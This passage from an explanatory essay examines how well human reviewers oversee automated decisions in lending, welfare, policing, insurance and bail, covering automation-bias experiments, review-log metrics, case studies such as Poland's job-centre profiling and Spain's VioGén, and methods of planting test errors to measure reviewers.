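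Putting a second person on the task may not help much. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss problems the machine had not flagged and to follow its wrong directives. Two people who see the same alarm can make the same mistake, so Uber's rule that two members of its risk team must agree before it deactivates an account seems less reassuring.

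Expertise offers only limited protection against automation bias. Pan's blog post *The HITL Rubber Stamp Problem* describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 percent to under 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 45.5 percent among those with more than 15 years' experience on average. The groups were small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the drops are very large for people doing their own job.

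### Letting people correct the machine

Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova tested what happens when people may adjust a recommendation, which is roughly what human-in-the-loop laws require. They summarise the experiment in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, on Oxford Law Blogs. In autumn 2021, 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Zurich, used short personal profiles to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. They could get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person.

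The researchers chose human estimates that almost exactly matched the model's and told the students that both sources were equally accurate, with an average error of 15 to 20 percentiles. Any difference in how the students treated the two sources therefore came from how the sources were labelled.

When the students had to accept the estimate unchanged, they chose the model 66 percent of the time. When they could adjust it, they chose the model 7 percentage points more often and felt more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They adjusted the model's estimates less often than nearly identical human estimates, which is evidence of automation bias.

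Most worryingly, the students were less likely to correct estimates that were far off than estimates that were slightly off, and when they did correct the far-off ones, they changed them by less. This held for both sources. A human check is supposed to do the opposite, and a bank that promises one mainly intends it to catch serious mistakes.

The students, though, were not experts, and a short profile gave them few ways to discover that an estimate was badly wrong. Sele and Chugunova say that the trade-off probably depends on the reviewer's expertise and access to the underlying information. A loan officer with Marta's payslips is much more likely to spot a large error than a student with a five-line profile.

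### Advice from language models

Language models can justify their recommendations in fluent prose, which might help a reviewer catch mistakes. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested this in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), in which 228 evaluators screened 48 real proposals for improving health. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 were experts and 156 were non-expert community screeners, and the advice came from GPT-4. One group received no advice, another saw only the model's verdict, and a third saw the verdict with a written rationale.

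Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators who saw an AI's recommendations were 19 percent more likely to agree with them than evaluators who did not. The unaided group's agreement rate is the important baseline, since people who never saw the recommendations still matched many of them by chance or because both were right. Pan instead gives the difference as 19 percentage points, with another 5 points when the model supplied rationales. If unaided evaluators matched the model 60 percent of the time, an increase of 19 percent would bring agreement to about 71 percent, while an increase of 19 percentage points would bring it to 79 percent.

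Following the AI was often sensible, since Lane and colleagues report that both groups with AI outperformed the group without it. They also report that adding rationales to the AI's verdicts made people more compliant but did not improve their decisions further. In a later account of the research, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, Wright (2026) instead reports that only the bare verdicts improved decision quality. The rationales led evaluators to reject more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced. They also suppressed "productive overrides", cases in which a person correctly rejects the machine's advice.

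The panel's judgment is a reasonable benchmark, but nobody yet knows which proposals would have succeeded. Evaluators who disagreed with both the AI and the panel may therefore sometimes have been right.

An explanation that lets Marta spot the mistake about her leave may therefore mislead her reviewer, who does not know the facts. A well-written account of why long unemployment predicts default could make the refusal look more convincing. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, note that language models can produce explanations that score highly for plausibility and coherence, and treat such explanations more as a reason people trust a system than as an aid to deciding. A bank should judge an explanation by whether reviewers who have it catch more errors.

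Reviewers may also choose not to read the explanation for an automated decision. Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as lending officers and reviewed real requests for $10,000 loans. They often declined to learn why an AI system had rated one borrower as riskier than another, even though the explanation could have revealed the influence of race or gender. They declined most often when their bonus depended on repayment, so a bank that pays its officers this way gives them a reason not to read the explanation.

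### People who don't defer

Besides automation bias, researchers have extensively studied *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when following it would be better. The largest experiment covered here with working professionals found more aversion than deference, but the software's bias still affected their decisions.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by researchers mainly from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They first had 528 people act as applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance, and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained software to predict the results. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and a "fair" version left them out.

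Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Some decided alone, and others saw grades from one of the two versions. They earned money according to how their chosen applicant had performed. The researchers told those with the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals largely relied on their own judgment. Even when the software clearly recommended one applicant, they chose that person only about 55 percent of the time, although most of them would have earned significantly more by always following it. They were no more likely to follow the fair version of the software than the discriminatory one.

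The generic software, which was discriminatory, nevertheless changed who got chosen. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women. With the fair software this preference disappeared, and with the generic software it turned into discrimination against women. The generic software also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair software did not remove bias by nationality.

A small influence can have this effect if it always points the same way. In 1,000 close choices between a man and a woman, managers alone might pick the woman 520 times. If the software changed their minds in only 50 of those cases, always towards the man, they would pick the woman 470 times. The managers' other disagreements with the software would not offset this unless they favoured women.

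These professionals would have had a high override rate, which many auditors would take as a sign of real review. They exercised judgment, but the software's bias still affected their decisions. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's in-house policy laboratory, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

Other research has found that people defer selectively, when the advice fits what they already believe. Gaudeul and colleagues cite, for example, public-sector experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation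 bias. But in the second experiment, participants tended to follow predictions of poor performance from either source when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

This is good evidence against the idea that people trust anything a computer produces, but it is less reassuring for someone in Marta's position. The comparison with a human expert shows whether reviewers defer more to the machine, but an applicant whose reviewer follows wrong advice is no better off because the reviewer would also have followed a colleague. Selective deference is also harder to detect. A bank's officers might catch 90 percent of planted errors overall but far fewer of those that confirm a stereotype, so the bank needs to plant errors in the files of different kinds of applicants.

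### Judging before seeing the advice

The most direct remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's. This is one of several *cognitive forcing functions*, features that make people think before they can accept advice. According to the title of a 2021 experiment cited in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024), such features can reduce overreliance on AI.

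*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) tested showing participants an algorithm's prediction only when a program predicted it would help, based on the participant's own initial prediction. These participants made more accurate predictions than people who received the advice every time, and better preserved the strengths that humans had over the algorithm. People who always saw the advice responded to it only weakly and often failed to recognise the cases where they needed it most. Over time, they also seemed to adopt some of the algorithm's weaknesses.

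Part of the benefit came from withholding misleading advice, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of judging first. The method also depends on a program that can detect when the algorithm is likely to be wrong. That program might not have flagged Marta's case, because nothing in the bank's data distinguished her leave from unemployment.

Recording a first judgment also lets the bank measure how the advice affects each officer. Suppose an officer gets 74 of 100 files right at first. After seeing the software's answers, the officer corrects 10 mistakes and changes 6 right answers to wrong ones. The bank can report both numbers, and the second is the direct harm from deference. Officers who become attached to their first answers may change nothing, which avoids these new errors but also loses the benefit of good advice.

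First judgments could take far more time than officers have. An officer with 200 files to clear in a four-hour morning has 72 seconds for each. If a proper first judgment takes ten minutes, the same officer can finish only 24, and the bank needs about eight times as many officers. The software would then save the bank very little. Asking for a first judgment on a random tenth of files would take much less time and still let the bank measure deference, but it would not protect applicants in the other nine tenths.

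Reviewers may also dislike the work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student test answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating, and preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses. That is a sensible use of limited time, but it would miss a refusal that the software issued confidently for a bad reason.

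In the experiment with flight crews, training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. That makes sense, since officers can be trained to question a refusal but have nothing to question when an error triggers no alert.

Another common proposal is to make people accountable, which Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested with professional pilots in simulated flights. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This may simply mean that careful pilots feel accountable, so a bank cannot assume that telling staff they are accountable would produce the same behaviour.

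In the same experiment, pilots explaining their decisions tended to "remember" seeing cues that had not been there. An officer who never opened the payslips could likewise sincerely write that they supported a refusal, so it is worth comparing reviewers' written reasons with the system's log of the documents they viewed.

### Green's case against human oversight policies

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other official texts from around the world. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

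He argues that little evidence supports any of these approaches. Restrictions on solely automated decisions encourage organisations to add a human whose role is only nominal. Discretion does not help if people use it badly, and he cites research in which people overrode good advice and followed bad advice. For example, police officers in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

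Texts that call for meaningful involvement generally say reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and weigh all the relevant information. Green replies that people often can already disagree but do it poorly, that explanations can increase trust in wrong advice, and that automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify the advice. People also give more weight to whatever an algorithm emphasises, often without noticing.

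Green's second charge is that these policies make matters worse by legitimising faulty systems. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, when sentencing. The court had doubts about the program's accuracy and fairness, but relied on judges' discretion and a list of written warnings. Green thinks that if the court would have rejected COMPAS without human oversight, it had little evidence for accepting it with oversight.

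Oversight also shifts blame onto the human overseers. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The investigators were careless, but they had not chosen to use the system.

Green does not want to leave decisions to algorithms alone. He proposes that an agency justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, and supply evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could use the algorithm only with democratic approval. He says officials who expect staff to overturn many of a system's decisions should improve the system or stop using it.

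Later work supports much of his first charge. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Performance fell in decision tasks but rose in tasks that involved creating something. Combining the two reduced performance when the AI was better than the human and improved it when the human was better. As software improves, then, adding a reviewer becomes more likely to lower average accuracy.

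Human review can still be useful when a person advised by software does worse than the better of the two alone. In the invented loan table, officers with advice do worse than the software but better than officers alone, and they correct the decisions for 8 of the 20 people the software got wrong. Whether those corrections outweigh the errors the officers introduce elsewhere depends on how serious each kind of error is.

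The conditions of review also matter. Faas and colleagues draw on a theory by Sterz and others that an overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge, control over their own actions and the motivation to do the job properly. Many reviewers lack at least one of these, so poor results may show that organisations have designed the work badly. Green acknowledges that staff did better in one setting, the child-welfare office where screeners overrode many wrong scores. The argument that poor design is to blame would be stronger if workshops like those of Faas and colleagues had measured whether reviewers catch more errors when their work is better designed, but their aim was to learn what reviewers need.

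Lawyers have also objected that accuracy is only part of the purpose of human oversight. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, include accountability and empathy among the kinds of fairness it can serve. Marta may reasonably want someone to hear her out and answer for the decision, even if that person is no more accurate than the software. But if an official listens kindly and then confirms a false refusal, she has received only part of what the bank promised.

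The charge that human oversight legitimises faulty systems is harder to test. Green's cases show officials using oversight to defend questionable technology, but not what they would have done without that defence. Some would have dropped the system, and others might have used it with no human check. His demand for evidence before adoption is the strongest part of the argument, and it doesn't depend on knowing what those officials would have done. An agency that had to show how many planted errors its reviewers catch would find it much harder to present cursory review as a safeguard.

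### From the laboratory to a caseload

The finding holds fairly well across different groups. Students, pilots and radiologists have all followed wrong advice, and biased software influenced hiring and banking professionals even though they were quite willing to reject its recommendations. A bank has no good reason to assume that its own officers are immune.

The size of the effect in experiments does not transfer to the workplace. Researchers need many instances of wrong advice to measure the effect, so participants may meet an error every few minutes. A busy officer who reviews 200 files a morning, using software that is wrong about one in 200, would meet about one error a morning, and checking the other 199 files would make no difference. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that organisations find it harder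 and more expensive to motivate overseers as AI becomes more reliable. Paid reviewers may therefore miss a larger share of errors than experimental participants do, even as the total number of errors falls.

An hour-long experiment also cannot show how years of reviewing affect a person's skill. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people stay competent to oversee AI through practice, and that AI now does the work that gave them this practice. An officer who has not assessed a loan from scratch since 2023 may no longer notice what an experienced lender would. The argument is plausible, but it is not a measurement. A bank could test it by giving the same blind files to new and long-serving reviewers every year.

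Employers influence reviewers in ways that few experiments reproduce. In interviews after the hiring and lending experiment, professionals told Gaudeul and colleagues that they saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also complained that they seldom learned whether their decisions, or the AI's, turned out well. Without that feedback, reviewers cannot learn which of the software's refusals to distrust.

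Real reviewers have some advantages over the participants in these experiments. They know their field's rules, can consult colleagues and make phone calls, and may learn over months that the software handles parental leave badly. Participants mostly judge a fixed file, and nobody writes in to say that the file is wrong. Review on request exists largely for people who do write in, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether a reviewer who has seen the refusal will give enough weight to a letter from Marta's employer. Researchers could test this by giving one group of officers the refusal and the file, and another group the same documents plus the letter.

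## Records of human review in deployed systems

A bank whose officers already review its software's decisions has some evidence about those reviews. Its case-management system usually stores the software's answer, the final answer, the reviewer's name, and when the reviewer opened and closed the file. Unlike a laboratory experiment, this log covers paid staff working on real cases over months or years. But nobody designed it as a test, and it rarely records which answer was correct.

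### Reading a review log

The override rate, the share of automated decisions that reviewers change, combines refusals turned into approvals with approvals turned into refusals. If a bank's officers changed 200 of 10,000 decisions, and 190 of those changes turned approvals into refusals, the review mostly protects the bank from bad loans and does little for people the software wrongly refused. The bank should therefore report the two kinds of change separately.

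Review times are most informative when they are short, since nobody can read twelve pages in four seconds. It also helps to compare how long officers spent on the files they confirmed and the files they changed. If a typical confirmed file was open for nine seconds and a typical changed one for six minutes, the officers are deciding at a glance which files to read, and the bank needs to know how accurate those quick decisions are.

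The log also shows how much reviewers differ. If the bank assigns files at random, each officer gets roughly the same mix, so large differences in override rates must come from the officers. With an average override rate of 2 percent, an officer who handles 1,000 files should change about 20, and chance alone would rarely push the number below 11 or above 29. An officer who changed 2 is probably not reading the files, and one who changed 70 may be applying her own rules. The comparison fails if the bank sends its hardest files to its most experienced staff.

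### The most errors a team can have caught

A low override rate, like the hypothetical Anna's zero in 1,000 files, may only mean that the software was right. The rate becomes informative when the bank knows roughly how often its software is wrong.

A reviewer can correct an error only by changing the software's answer, so the number of errors caught cannot exceed the number of overrides. Dividing both by the number of errors gives an upper limit:

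share of errors caught ≤ override rate ÷ machine error rate

Suppose the software decides 10,000 cases and gets 500 wrong, and reviewers change 100 decisions. Even if every change fixed a mistake, the reviewers caught at most 20 percent of the mistakes. If only 70 of the changes were right, they caught 14 percent. The number of changes sets only an upper limit on the number of mistakes caught. A team that changes more decisions than the software gets wrong may still have caught none of the mistakes, like Carla, who reversed decisions at random.

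The bank has to estimate the software's error rate without relying on the overrides. It could have staff decide a random sample of files without seeing the software's decisions, then investigate the disagreements. If it checks 400 files this way and finds the software wrong on 20, the estimated error rate is 5 percent, though the true rate could plausibly be between 3.3 and 7.6 percent. If reviewers override 1 percent of decisions, the most they can have caught is between 13 and 31 percent of the software's errors, which is poor even at the top of the range.

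In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article about AI systems that write and test software, Ghanem (2026) proposes comparing the same two rates. He adds that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing. That test is too strict for a short record. If the software is wrong on 1 percent of files, a reviewer who has seen only 50 has about a 61 percent chance of never having encountered an error. The chance falls to about 5 percent after 300 files and to roughly 1 in 23,000 after Anna's 1,000.

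### Poland's job centres

In 2014 Poland's public job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could apply for. About a third were assigned the third profile, and most of them had no support available. The counsellor who conducted the interview could change the profile. Counsellors did so in 0.58 percent of cases, according to ministry data that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

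Counsellors changed only 0.58 percent of the software's profiles. Yet 49.3 percent of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, though hardly any did so often. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor, so one who profiled each of them once and changed 0.58 percent would have made one or two changes.

The ministry's figures do not include an error rate. If the software misclassified one person in 100, counsellors could have corrected up to 58 percent of the mistakes. If it misclassified one in 20, they corrected less than 12 percent. The charitable interpretation therefore holds only if the software was very accurate, but *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"), by Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, found that the algorithm failed basic methodological standards. It is also unclear what would count as a mistake,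 since the profiles were meant to reflect "employment potential", which nobody can verify afterwards.

The counsellors' working conditions make rubber-stamping more plausible. Counsellors knew the system logged every change, and they had to type a justification that the ministry could inspect. The average interview in December 2014 took 5.2 minutes. The software filled in 8 of the 24 answers from existing records, which left the counsellor about 20 seconds for each of the others. In 2015, 69 percent of interviews took four minutes or less.

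However, the override rate leaves out much of what the counsellors did. They asked open questions and then chose from a list of answers that the unemployed person could not see. Homelessness was not among the listed reasons for difficulty finding work. Staff told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that they ticked "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead, or made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) describes counsellors who adjusted a profile to suit what the person wanted. Most of this human judgment, some of it helpful and some prejudiced, happened before the software produced a result. A log that starts with the score would not include it, so an organisation also needs to record changes to the inputs.

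The ministry had promoted profiling as an objective replacement for the subjective assessments of its frontline staff, and it kept the algorithm secret until an administrative court ruled against the ministry in 2016. In an official evaluation, 44 percent of job-centre staff called the tool useless in their daily work. In *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018), Poland's Constitutional Tribunal struck down one of the provisions behind the scheme, effective twelve months later, and the government stopped using the software in 2019. Its decision did not depend on how rarely counsellors intervened. The tribunal also held that the law did not have to provide a separate appeal against a profile, so the counsellor's power to change a profile mattered a great deal to anyone given the wrong one.

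### Spain's VioGén

Police in most of Spain use software called VioGén to estimate whether a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that an officer answered 35 questions after interviewing the woman, and the software rated her risk at one of five levels, from negligible to extreme. High levels lead to patrols and monitoring of the man, and low levels lead mainly to follow-up calls. Officers may overrule the software, but officials said officers accepted its score about 95 percent of the time.

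That figure has circulated for more than a decade. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), which the Spanish organisation Eticas carried out without access to the software or its data, takes it from a 2014 thesis. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* also attributes it to a 2014 study. At one point the Eticas audit gives it as 95 percent of *officers*, which is a different claim, as the Polish figures show.

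A second version of the software came into use in October 2024, and The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reported a major overhaul the following January. A police official quoted by Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy (2025) said that the new version had more risk indicators and better calibration. New rules for officers took effect on 1 July 2025, according to the same ministry's *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025). The old override rate reflects the earlier software and rules, so it is a poor guide to what Spanish officers do now.

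It is also hard to tell how many of the scores were wrong. According to the Interior Ministry, 14 percent of women at low risk and 8 percent of those at negligible risk reported further harm. But a woman at low risk may be attacked again even if the officer and the software assessed the available facts correctly. To apply the upper limit, the police would need blind assessments of a random sample of the same files.

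The New York Times examined judicial reports on 98 women killed by partners or former partners after a VioGén assessment, and found that the software had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk. The ministry objected that some of these killings came more than a year after the first assessment and that a different partner committed others. The software also separated the two groups to some degree, since about 83 percent of women with active cases had ratings this low, compared with 56 percent of the women in the reports. Even so, the figures show that a low rating did not justify an officer in ending their inquiries.

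A Spanish case shows why it matters whether an override raises or lowers a risk rating. In September 2020, according to del Pozo Pérez (2023), Spain's National Court held the Interior Ministry liable for the Civil Guard's poor protection of a woman who had reported her husband. The algorithm had rated her at low risk, and the officers reduced this to the lowest level without further inquiries. The New York Times recounts what is probably the same case, but attributes the lowest rating to the algorithm, VioGén. If del Pozo Pérez is right, this decision would appear in a log among the few in which police used their own judgment, although their change made the rating less accurate.

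Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who helped create VioGén, told the Australian broadcaster ABC News that officers with long experience of the tool tend to trust its results, and that it reduces bias in their own judgments. Police unions blame workload, and in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 women. The police could test these explanations by comparing busy and quiet days in their own logs. The software's accuracy does not depend on how many cases arrive that day, so if officers overrule it less often on busy days, and the cases are otherwise similar, they are probably short of time.

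### Two American insurers

The best-known US figure on the speed of human review, an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, comes from *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, a 2023 ProPublica article based partly on internal documents from the health insurer Cigna. The company's software compared each claim with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considered a test or procedure acceptable. It passed mismatches to a doctor, who could reject them in batches. The average covers more than 300,000 claims that Cigna's doctors denied this way over two months in 2022.

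At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time, whereas five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours. No one can read a file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors did not read the files, whatever the error rate. Many of the denials may still have been correct, because the claims fell outside the patients' cover, but the doctors could not have known which ones.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the process speeds up payment for routine claims and doesn't deny anyone care, because the review comes after treatment. The patient may still have to pay the bill, though. In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of a lawsuit over the practice to proceed.

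UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, used software called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need care in a nursing or rehabilitation facility after leaving hospital. In a lawsuit filed in Minnesota in November 2023, patients' families allege that the company relied on these predictions to cut off payment against doctors' advice. They also allege that it told employees to keep stays within 1 percent of the predicted length and disciplined those who did not.

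If that target applied to each patient, an employee could not add even one day to a predicted stay of 20 days. If it applied to an employee's average, one patient could stay longer only if another left earlier than predicted. Either way, employees would have had little authority to disagree, whatever their job descriptions allowed. The company's records could help settle whether employees judged patients independently. Where an answer is a number, the useful measure is the gap between the predicted and the approved stay. These gaps would vary widely if employees judged each patient independently and cluster near zero if they worked to a target.

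UnitedHealth says that it does not use the tool to make coverage decisions, and that these depend on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. In February 2025 the court dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith to continue, because the insurer had stated in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. At that stage a court assumes the allegations are true. The families also allege that the tool is wrong 90 percent of the time, a figure they derive from successful appeals. People who appeal are a selected group, so the figure cannot be used as the error rate in the upper limit.

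### When the screen displayed the wrong score

Unlike the Polish and Spanish figures, the data in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) include a record of which scores were wrong. The paper studies the child-welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to investigate reports of neglect or abuse. In August 2016 the county gave the workers software that scored each call from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. If the predicted risk that a child would end up in care reached 18, the screen labelled the investigation mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip it.

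The county later discovered that some database queries had returned zeros in place of a family's real history, so the workers had seen wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores and compared both the displayed and corrected scores with what the workers did.

Workers investigated 66 percent of the calls that the screen labelled mandatory, and 57 percent of those that carried the label by mistake. The corresponding override rates, 34 and 43 percent, are very high for a label that took a supervisor's approval to remove. It is hard to tell how much workers deferred to the mistaken labels, because many of the errors were small and workers may have had other good reasons to investigate.

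The workers did better when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher, and around 30 percent of the rest. They investigated calls that should have carried the mandatory label about equally often whatever the screen displayed, even when the risk score was more than 12 points too low. Their suspicions also tended to be justified, since more than half of the underrated calls they investigated in the 11 to 15 range led to services for the family, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated calls.

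De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this mainly to the information workers had. Workers heard the caller's account and could open the county's records, which still contained the history that the software had counted as zero. They also had time to look, and had learned to make these decisions before the software existed. The software gave no explanation for its scores. The researchers suspect that showing the figures behind each score might have exposed the fault, but might equally have persuaded workers that they did not need to consult the records.

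A comparison with Poland narrows this down a little. The Polish counsellors also met the person, and those who had worked there before 2014 had done the job without a score. Overriding was awkward in both places. But the Polish counsellors had only about five minutes per interview, and their ministry treated their judgment as the problem, while Allegheny County did not expect its workers to follow the score in every case. The county's workers also had a practical reason to disagree with the score, since the agency could investigate only about 45 percent of calls. Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, which was too short to use any information in the file.

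The study was retrospective and observational, so it cannot show which of these conditions mattered most. A recalculated score can also be wrong about a family. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that workers who had never handled calls without the software might do worse. But the study is good evidence that workers can correct a machine's errors on the job, and that an override rate near zero is not inevitable.

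### Planting errors on purpose

The fault in Allegheny County's system was in effect an accidental test. An organisation can run a deliberate test by inserting known errors and measuring the share its reviewers catch, rather than only finding an upper limit on that share.

The test needs realistic errors, so Marta's bank could take closed files for which it has established the right decision and introduce the kinds of mistakes its software makes, drawn from past complaints and audits. It might recode a period of parental leave as unemployment and run the software again, so that the score, the recommendation and any explanation all fit the false entry. If it only replaced "approve" with "refuse", the file would contradict itself and the error would be much easier to spot. An experienced officer should then check that the altered file contains enough information to reveal the mistake. The bank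 also needs similar files without errors, because otherwise a reviewer who overturned every decision would get a perfect result.

Ghanem suggests testing whether planted errors are realistic by dividing the share of the software's own errors that a reviewer misses by the share of independently planted errors that the same reviewer misses. If loan officers miss 40 percent of the planted errors, but a blind recheck of real files shows that they miss 70 percent of the software's own errors, the ratio is 1.75. This means that either the planted errors are too easy to spot or the officers tend to overlook the same things as the software. Ghanem's article is conceptual and reports no experiment, but the calculation would work just as well for loans as for computer code.

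The precision of the measured catch rate depends on the number of errors planted. If reviewers catch 60 of 100, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 50 to 70 percent. That is enough to tell a working review from one that exists in name only, but not to detect a modest improvement after training. If they catch 12 of 20, the interval runs from about 39 to 78 percent, so a bank that wants a separate result for each officer, or for people returning from leave, needs about 100 planted errors for each result. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many errors.

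Planting that many errors quickly would spoil the test, because people search harder when they expect to find something. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. A bank whose software is wrong on 1 percent of files should therefore plant errors sparingly. At one planted error per 200 files, an officer who reviews 200 files a day would see 100 of them in about five months, and a team of ten would in two weeks.

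Airports have long used a version of this method called *threat image projection*. Software inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray picture of a real passenger's bag. As soon as the screener responds or fails to respond, a message explains that the image was a test. This delays the passenger by a few seconds at most. But screeners usually look for threats without first seeing a machine's decision, so the method measures how well they search. A bank mostly needs to know whether its officers will contradict an automated decision they have already seen.

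Tests of loan review are harder to separate from real applicants, and a careless test could do real harm. If the bank planted a false refusal in a genuine application and the officer confirmed it, the applicant would lose a loan because of the test. The bank should use invented applicants or altered copies of closed files, and its system should stop each test case before it produces a letter, a credit bureau entry or training data for the next version of the software. Test cases also take time away from real ones. Testing one file in 200 takes little time, but reviewers with an urgent queue may not be able to spare even that.

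Tests of human review in child protection or domestic violence must never introduce false scores into real cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that it would not have been ethical to create the wrong scores they studied as a randomised experiment. A police force could test its officers with invented reports, but not by giving a real woman a falsely low score.

Reviewers should know that tests take place, but not which files are tests. Knowing this will probably make them more careful, so the measured catch rate applies to a team that expects testing and may fall if the tests stop. Ghanem recommends changing the test cases regularly and keeping them secret, since anyone who learns them can prepare for them. If managers can use the results to cut an officer's bonus for a missed error but never for an unnecessary reversal, she has a strong incentive to overturn doubtful decisions indiscriminately,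 which will raise the catch rate without improving her judgment.

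## Field experiments in bail, lending and hiring

In a field experiment, an organisation handles real cases in randomly assigned ways, and researchers track what happens to the people. Planted errors and review logs can't show how the same applicants would have fared without a human in the process. Laboratory experiments make that comparison, but their results don't affect whether anyone gets a loan or goes to jail.

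Experiments need to assign people to human reviewers at random because organisations rarely do. If Marta's bank has officers check only the applications that look doubtful, the borrowers they check will default more often, however good the officers are. If the bank introduces a review in January and compares that year with the one before, the difference may come from rising unemployment. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that researchers typically consider randomised trials the strongest evidence of cause and effect. It adds that software affects people through what decision-makers do with its predictions, which is a reason to test the software and the decision-makers together.

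Three studies have used chance in this way, each at a different point in the process.

| | Bail in Wisconsin | Loans on LendingClub | Hiring in the Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|
| What chance decided | Whether the judge saw a risk score | Which borrowers got a human check, in part | Who conducted the interview |
| Who had the last word | A judge | Software, or a human reviewer after it | A human recruiter |
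| What the researchers followed | Missed court dates and new crimes | Defaults | Offers, job starts and retention |

Only the lending study compares people whose result came from software alone with people whose result a human had checked, but it relied least on random assignment.

### A judge with and without the score

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to score the person's risk of missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a violent crime. A fixed formula turns these scores into a recommendation of release or cash bail. For 30 months from 2017 to 2019, software calculated the PSA in every case, but judges saw it only in randomly selected cases.

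Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests from this trial. Their counts show how seeing the recommendation changed the share of people who had to post cash bail:

| Algorithm's recommendation | Judge did not see it | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |
| Cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
| Everyone | 25% (238 of 943) | 26% (243 of 948) |

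Showing the judge the algorithm's recommendation changed who had to pay cash bail. The overall rate of cash bail barely moved, so an auditor who looked only at the bottom row would miss this effect. Arrestees with a harsh recommendation were about 8 percentage points more likely to face cash bail when the judge saw it, and those with a lenient one were about 3 points less likely. The judge agreed with the algorithm 5.6 points more often.

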